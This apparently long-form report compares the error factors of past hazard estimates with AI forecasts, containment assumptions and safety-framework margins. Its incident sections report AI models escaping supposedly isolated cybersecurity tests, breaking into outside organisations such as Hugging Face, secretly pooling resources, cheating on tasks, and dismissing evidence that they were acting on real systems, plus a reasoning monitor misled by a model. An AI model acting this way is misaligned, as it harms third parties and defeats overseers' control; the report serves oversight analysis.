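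|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Bravo, yield | 6 megatons | 15 | 2.5 too low | Model |
| Size | Romeo, yield | 4 megatons | 11 | 2.75 too low | Model |
| Size | Koon, yield | 1 megaton | 0.11 | 9.1 too high | Model |
| Size | Union, yield | 3–4 megatons | 6.9 | 2.0 too low | Probably model |
| Size | Yankee's replacement device, yield | 9.5 megatons | 13.5 | 1.4 too low | Unclear |
| Size | Nectar, yield | 1.8 megatons | 1.69 | 1.1 too high | Unclear |
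| Size | Bravo, width of cloud | 15 miles | 66–100 | 4.4–6.7 too low | Model |
| Size | Fukushima Daiichi, tsunami (1966) | 3.1 m | 13 | 4.2 too low | Model |
| Size | Fukushima Daiichi, tsunami (2009) | 6.1 m | 13 | 2.1 too low | Model |
| Size | Onagawa, tsunami (1960s) | About 3 m | About 13 | 4.3 too low | Unclear |
| Size | Onagawa, tsunami (2002) | 13.6 m | About 13 | 1.05 too high | Unclear |
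| Size | Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2, shaking | Design value | 2.2 times as strong | 2.2 too low | Unclear |
| Number | vCJD, total deaths (2000) | 63–136,000 | 178 | Inside the range | Parameter |
| Number | vCJD, further deaths (2003) | 40 | 53 | 1.3 too low | Unclear |
| Number | vCJD, further cases (2010) | 390 | About 10 | About 40 too high | Model |
| Number | Ebola, reported cases without further action | 550,000 | At most 19,500 | At least 28 too high | Model, and partly the response |
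| Number | COVID-19 deaths in the US, expert surveys | 150,000–250,000 | 336,802 | 1.3–2.2 too low | Unclear |
| Number | COVID-19 deaths in the US, federal model | 81,000 | 336,802 | 4.2 too low | Unclear |
| Number | COVID-19 deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 75,346 | 2.5 too low | Unclear |
| Number | COVID-19 infections in the UK | 4 million | 6.4 million | 1.6 too low | Unclear |
| Duration | Sheep restrictions, longest | 21 days | 9,478 days | 450 too low | Model |
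| Probability | Severe core damage, per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 or less | 1 in 6,700 | At least 15 too low | Unclear |
| Probability | Containment damage at Fukushima Daiichi, per unit per year | 1.0–1.5 in 100 million | 3 of 4 units in 2011 | Too few events | Model |
| Probability | Loss of a space shuttle, per launch | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 135 | About 1,500 too low | Unclear |
| Probability | Escape from the Kansas laboratory in 50 years | 70%, then 0.11% | Not yet known | At least one is off by about 25 or more | Unclear |

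The median error factor is about 2.3 for the 12 sizes and 2.5 for the seven numbers that have a single error factor. Nine of the 12 sizes were too low. But all 12 come from the Castle tests or the 2011 earthquake, and several share a cause, so they provide much less evidence than 12 unrelated estimates would.

Most estimates of the number affected were also too low, but the two largest errors, for Ebola and vCJD, were overestimates. Only one estimate was of a duration, so there is no typical error factor for durations. That estimate was off by a factor of 450 only for the farms that stayed under restrictions longest.

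Apart from that one, the largest errors are in probabilities, and these errors are also the least certain. The loss of two shuttles is consistent with a true rate between about one in 550 and one in 19 flights, so NASA's estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 180 to 5,300. A single accident is even weaker evidence of a rate. Plous quotes a Ukrainian minister who, two months before Chernobyl, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. If he meant the rate per reactor, a world with 400 reactors would still have a meltdown about every 25 years, so the accident did not prove him wrong.

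Where the cause is known, nearly every error above a factor of 2 was a model error. This may be partly because people investigating a failure are likely to look for a missing mechanism and stop when they find one. The one clear parameter error, in the vCJD estimate of 2000, produced a range so wide that it included the outcome.

### How the cases compare with the collections

The collections mostly measure errors against the ranges experts gave, so they do not suggest a single error factor. They suggest widening ranges about twofold for measurements and fourfold for projections. A few of the historical estimates also came with ranges, so one can calculate how much wider those ranges would have had to be, on a logarithmic scale, to contain the outcome.

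| Estimate | Best estimate and range | Outcome | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo, yield | 4 (1.5–7) megatons | 11 | 1.8 times |
| Koon, yield | 1 (0.3–2.5) megatons | 0.11 | 1.8 times |
| Yankee's replacement device, yield | 9.5 (7.5–11.5) megatons | 13.5 | 1.8 times |
| vCJD, further cases (2010) | 390 (84–3,000) | About 10 | 2.4 times |

All four ranges were misses, so they can't show how often ranges fail. But the widening they needed is within what the collections suggest, even though at least three of the four involved a model error. Estimates with no range, such as those of a three-week sheep ban and a 3.1-metre tsunami, would have been harder to correct.

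Most of the estimates in the historical cases were too low, while Shlyakhter found that energy projections were too high about as often as too low. Selection probably explains much of this difference, because a hazard that turns out smaller than expected rarely leads to an inquiry. Hazard experts might also tend to estimate too low, especially when they work for the organisation that wants to go ahead. The energy projections can't show whether they do, since few people have a reason to want those projections low.

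The collections also differ on how large the worst errors are, and they may understate them. Shlyakhter left out the quarter of energy projections with the most extreme errors, reasoning that uncertainty about the model's parameters could not explain them. Errors in the model itself could explain them, and such errors caused most of the historical estimates that were off by large factors.

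## AI capability estimates and test containment compared with what happened

The record of estimates is shorter for AI than for earthquakes or epidemics, but enough outcomes are now known to check some of them. Models have reached several levels of ability earlier than forecasters predicted. Developers have assumed that the environments where they test dangerous abilities are cut off from the internet, but in 2026 some discovered that theirs were not.

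### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about the risks of AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute collected the forecasts before anyone knew those answers, so they were not selected for being wrong, as famous forecasting failures are.

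The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
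| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single event of this kind can't give a meaningful error factor, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Four such events are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether they were independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But the same general improvement in AI probably produced all four, so they may be little stronger as evidence than one. Even then, the chance of all four can't be higher than that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for specialists.

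These forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 60 and 32 times too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 1.7 to 2.1 times what the two groups had expected.

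Across the 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend will continue. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Combining forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, as it did for epidemics. The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term catastrophic risk, so the scores are little help in deciding whose estimate of that risk to trust.

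A second study by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), found a longer delay. Most of the biology and biosecurity experts it surveyed did not expect AI to match a team of leading virologists on a specialist test before 2030. A model released in April 2025 had already matched them, so the typical forecast was late by about five years or more. The median expert estimated that this ability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Nobody can check those two probabilities, and a high test score doesn't show that a model is useful in a laboratory. But a government that had scheduled its safeguards for 2030 would have gone about five years without them when, by the median expert's estimate, the risk was five times as high as before.

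Forecasters who knew about these surprises have still underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies how fast AI is advancing, published predictions for the year. By February, with ten months of the year left, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

### What test scores can miss

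FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The score rose about 20-fold, and the share of unsolved problems fell about 40-fold. Neither ratio measures how much more capable the models became, because a score cannot go above 100%.

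The speed of the rise matters more for an evaluation cutoff. If the odds of solving a problem grew at a steady rate over those 14 months, the best score rose from 20% to 80% in about six months. A developer that tested twice a year against a 50% cutoff could have found its models far below the cutoff in one test and far above it in the next.

Once models solve nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer detect further progress. A blogger's review of Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research had reached this point. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

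A low score can also be the fault of the test. *Under-elicitation* means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out all it can do, for example by giving it too few attempts, too little time to reason, or no tools. The number of attempts matters most when a single success is enough to cause harm. If a model succeeds in a fraction $p$ of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in $n$ attempts is

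$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time looks weak if testers give it one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. In practice the gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller, because a model that lacks the knowledge a task requires will probably keep failing.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as adding tools and writing better prompts. It expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Developers call training computation adjusted for better methods *effective compute*.

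The testing nonprofit METR got a more mixed result in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024). OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 raised its score on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, but METR's own additions raised it by only 8, which could have been chance. Outside testers who make a reasonable effort may therefore miss what a developer, or a determined user, can get from the same model. Both measurements are old for this field, and newer models already include many of these improvements, so the gains today could be quite different.

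### How fast time horizons double

METR measures models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time $t$, a curve of this kind gives the chance of success as

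$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%. If $\beta$ were 1, the chance would reach 80% only on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours could be relied on at that level for tasks of about seven hours.

In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time for models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

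Errors in a doubling time compound, as they did in the Ebola projections. Someone who assumed 165 days when the true figure was 110 would underestimate the horizon a year later by a factor of about 2.2, or about 1.5 if they assumed 131 days. Some of the change between the estimates may be real acceleration, which no forecaster could have found in the earlier data.

METR's measurements show how fast time horizons are growing more reliably than how long they are. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.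 ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who extrapolated from the period of easier gains would have overestimated how fast the horizon would grow afterwards.

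A single model can also arrive well ahead of a trend. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded from public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the ability to exploit flaws grew as fast as METR's time horizons, seven months would be almost two doublings, or a factor of 3.9. Epoch studied this model because it stood out, so its estimate indicates how large such a jump can be but not how often one happens.

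### Forecasts that may have been too high

Some forecasts of AI progress look far too high when checked against work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of task that OpenAI and Google report their models completing internally at 80% success. The extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The task lengths in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

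Much of this gap exists because the two quantities cover different kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly have answers that a computer can check, while research inside a company is messier. METR's own tests support this reading. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

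The factors of 33 to 114 therefore mostly show how inaccurate a forecast of test results can be when it is used to predict ordinary work. At METR's doubling time, they would correspond to about 18 to 25 months of growth, or more if Naam is right that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the trend. But AI 2027 can also look too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the research speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

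### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. The company's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

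The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any error in the historical cases and much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's staff later said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, so the evidence did not justify stating publicly, with such confidence, that the figure was below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

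METR then spent from August to October studying Anthropic's data. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

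Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that the evidence wouldn't help other developers. METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, read its findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the filing came almost four months late, slightly longer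 than time horizons take to double.

Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The index showed 1.9, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. If only the extra progress is counted, Greenblatt expected 15% to 30% and the index showed 90%, which makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3 to 6.

The speed-up also depends on what is getting faster. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how this could fit with a doubling of overall progress. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to research, so speeding up research by a factor of $s$ with the same computing power takes $s^2$ times as much labour. Better software is only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace means finding software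 improvements 2 to 3 times as fast, which takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate to about 10 times the labour. The polls consisted of emoji reactions in a chat program, so their agreement with her estimate is weak evidence.

### OpenAI's tests and the Hugging Face break-in

Developers test how dangerous a model could be by giving it difficult cybersecurity exercises with some of its safeguards switched off, and they rely on isolation to keep the exercises from harming anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of such a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

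OpenAI had believed that the models could not reach the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between models to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May, both during training. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the models' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed a route it knew about and rebuilt the affected system. But the leaders who dealt with the outage did not understand what the earlier team had seen. Cybersecurity tests resumed, and by 8 July the models had reached the internet again.

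The models broke into Hugging Face over the following days. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it. Investigators found the activity after a security alert at OpenAI on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI had wrongly believed for 54 days that its models were isolated, although people inside the company had seen evidence against this for most of that time. Information about the fallout from Bravo also took hours to reach anyone who could act on it.

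The first account also understated the damage. On 22 July, the press was reporting a break-in at Hugging Face (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By the end of the month, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that the models had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported.

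OpenAI's investigators traced much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another were among those 198. Models that were supposed to work alone pooled their discoveries and computing power, which OpenAI says gave them abilities well beyond those of any single model. Testing the models in isolation would have missed these abilities, so the incident revealed under-elicitation as well as a failure of containment. Most of the models involved had also got correct answers by cheating, so a score that counted those answers would overstate their skill.

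### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. An outside company had built the tests, and both it and Anthropic believed the tests had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models' instructions described everything as a simulation.

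Anthropic found the three cases on 24 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had reached two victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company discovered that its review had missed some runs with internet access, which included a fourth case, from January.

| Test | What testers believed | What was true | How it came to light | Time until discovery |
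|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Models could not reach the internet or one another | They could do both | A security alert | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic, three cases from April | An outside company's tests were offline | The tests were connected | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| Anthropic, one case in January | The same | The same | Gathering records for METR | About 7 months |

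The developers expected no organisations to be harmed, so an error factor for that number would be meaningless. The delays are easier to compare, and a different kind of safeguard had a longer one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company failed to notice an eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. It found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence of how often containment fails than a list of incidents that became public, but the search could still have missed some. If it catches a share $s$ of incidents, its chance of finding all four is $s^4$, which is 5% when $s$ is 0.47. Finding all four is therefore compatible with missing half of such incidents, and the evidence is weaker still because the searchers knew about these four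 in advance.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as mainly operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation. The models had tended to dismiss strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

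Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated behaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that could not be solved within its limits and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. When Anthropic later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. One kind of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it read the model's reasoning and concluded from it that the environment was simulated. The model's judgement and the monitor could both fail for the same reason, like the safeguards at the Kansas laboratory.

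Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and that the model then took unauthorised actions online. The testers understood the environment but misjudged how the model would behave in it. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three.

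### Pauses and new controls

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of internet access. It has since set requirements for outside companies that run its models without safeguards, and added stricter isolation and live monitoring. The monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, though Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about. It also gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

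OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the break-in was one reason. OpenAI had also determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it was rewriting a safety framework that mostly dated from 2023.

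Despite the August changes, a research model gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also has its strongest models continually test the containment, so it no longer has to assume the isolation works.

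## The margins written into AI safety frameworks and rules

AI developers can build a margin into their safety frameworks by setting the evaluation cutoff below the capability threshold and testing often enough to catch a model between the two. They can also commit to using the stronger safeguards whenever tests don't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has tried both and published its reasons for changing its approach.

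### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, included a numerical margin (Anthropic, 2023). It divided models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic wanted stronger security in place before it trained such a model.

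Testers can't measure a model's abilities continuously during training, because serious tests take time and often require fine-tuning the model first. Between two tests, a model could go well past the cutoff. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed for cutoffs that a model would reach with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous. Because this buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model that narrowly missed the cutoff would still be short of the danger level at the next test, and training could continue while testers worked. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

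Let $C^*$ be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, and $s(C)$ the test score of a model with effective compute $C$. The cutoff should then be

$$s_{\text{cutoff}} = s\left(\frac{C^*}{6}\right)$$

Anthropic had to estimate both $C^*$ and the function $s$ for models that nobody had built yet.

Under the policy's second, smaller allowance, a model counted as level 3 if someone could give it the dangerous ability by spending less than 1% of its original training cost on fine-tuning, tools or better prompts. This was meant to account for thieves improving a stolen model.

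If a model reached the cutoff before the level 3 security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the tests were too cautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold, it would write new ones. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. Anthropic expected that later safety levels might need a larger buffer, or tests at every doubling of effective compute.

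### Why Anthropic dropped the number

The sixfold buffer lasted 13 months. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

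The same review found that some tests had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This under-elicitation reduces a margin, because a model that scores below its real ability reaches the cutoff later than it should. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the numerical buffer with general requirements. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently what precise buffer to require. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but tested for post-training improvements every six months instead of every three, because three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

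Anthropic was right that it could not justify the figure of six, but people in other fields use rough margins because they don't know the exact one needed. Builders, for example, add a foot of freeboard without knowing exactly how wrong the flood map is. Anthropic could have kept sixfold as a minimum, or made the buffer larger to allow for its uncertainty. The objection is that a number nobody can check may make people overconfident.

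Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy left an unspecified margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing, and called such effects very difficult to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could allow less than a fourfold increase before the safeguards were ready.

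Anthropic also used an easier ability as an early warning of a more dangerous one. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered this enough to rule out that the model had reached either of its two thresholds for automated AI research. The best public models can now complete much longer tasks, so a checkpoint at that level would no longer rule out much.

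Version 2.0 had also removed a trigger. In 2023, early signs of autonomous replication required level 3 safeguards, but a year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need them. Critics may see this as moving a threshold when models get close to it, but it could also be a fair correction of an overestimate, which the 2023 policy had allowed for. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which it is unless a developer decides in advance what evidence would justify raising a threshold.

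### The zone of ambiguity

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, the month this version took effect.

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that when it applied its thresholds, some models had clearly come close to one, but it could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models could pass most of the quick and easy tests of knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because someone who wants to cause harm needs more than knowledge.

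Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer that waits for better evidence about one model before applying safeguards can therefore leave later models without them.

Anthropic applied the safeguards while the danger was still uncertain, whereas TEPCO in 2008 kept its old tsunami design height while it waited for further study. A developer that acts as soon as it can no longer rule out danger gets a margin as wide as the range of capability in which danger can be neither ruled out nor confirmed. Nobody knows how wide that range is. The margin also depends on the tests, because the developer may wrongly rule out danger if a model hides its ability or testers fail to bring it out.

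Anthropic could take this precaution because it could put the level 3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. It warned that this might not be true of higher levels, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND in which the strictest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible". A developer that can't provide the stronger safeguards has to stop or slow down instead, which makes acting early much more expensive. Anthropic also found that it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, because it was uncertain itself.

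Automated research posed a similar problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached it, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, roughly what the policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold.

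### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no numerical buffer and no fixed interval of effective compute between tests. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At METR's latest doubling time, models' time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. Anthropic partly makes up for this growth by separately analysing any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those already covered.

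Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress and automation could plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together. Doubling that pace would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

Counting expected progress gives Anthropic a margin in time, because it can act on a forecast before it observes the doubling. But Anthropic does not specify how far ahead to look or how likely the doubling has to be. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from consecutive days. In the first, Anthropic did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second, the November filing, Anthropic announced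 that it had met the threshold.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the filing was about future models. But the difference matters, since some of Anthropic's commitments apply only once a model has crossed the threshold. One is to have an outside expert review any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions.

A margin also needs a rule for what the developer does when a model reaches the cutoff. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if that happened before the safeguards were ready. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. For other cases, it publishes recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

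Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That might be true, but as a result the distance between a cutoff and a threshold no longer reliably determines what the company does. Anthropic can still do more than it has promised. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

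### The European Union's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

The margin has to allow for the possibilities that a model's abilities may improve after testing, that people may find ways around the safeguards, and that the assessment itself may be wrong. For errors in the assessment, the Code gives the examples of under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Allowing for historical accuracy means that developers should look at how wrong such estimates have been and leave room for errors of that size. Shlyakhter's method similarly widens new ranges according to a field's past errors.

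The Code gives no number and does not define which assessments count as similar. A developer could count only its own tests of earlier models, but most of these have no known outcome to check against, because nobody learns a model's exact level of ability. It could also include forecasts of AI progress or estimates of other hazards, which have clearer outcomes but are less like a model test. A developer that wants a small margin has an incentive to pick the comparison with the fewest known errors. Regulators could prevent this by specifying the record that developers must use, or by asking them to justify leaving parts of it out.

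Measure 7.2 requires developers to give details of their safety margins in the Model Report they send to the EU's AI Office. They must publish only a summary, and only as far as is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may know of margins that the public does not. It is unclear whether any published model report includes a safety margin.

Developers publish reasons why their assessments might be wrong. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly with scale. Measure 4.1 covers these kinds of uncertainty. But a list of limitations doesn't show how much room the developer left for them. To state a margin, the developer would have to write something like "we think danger begins at a score of 60%, and we act at 30% because our earlier estimates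 were off by this much".

American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and explain how they assess whether a model has reached them, but it does not require a margin.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

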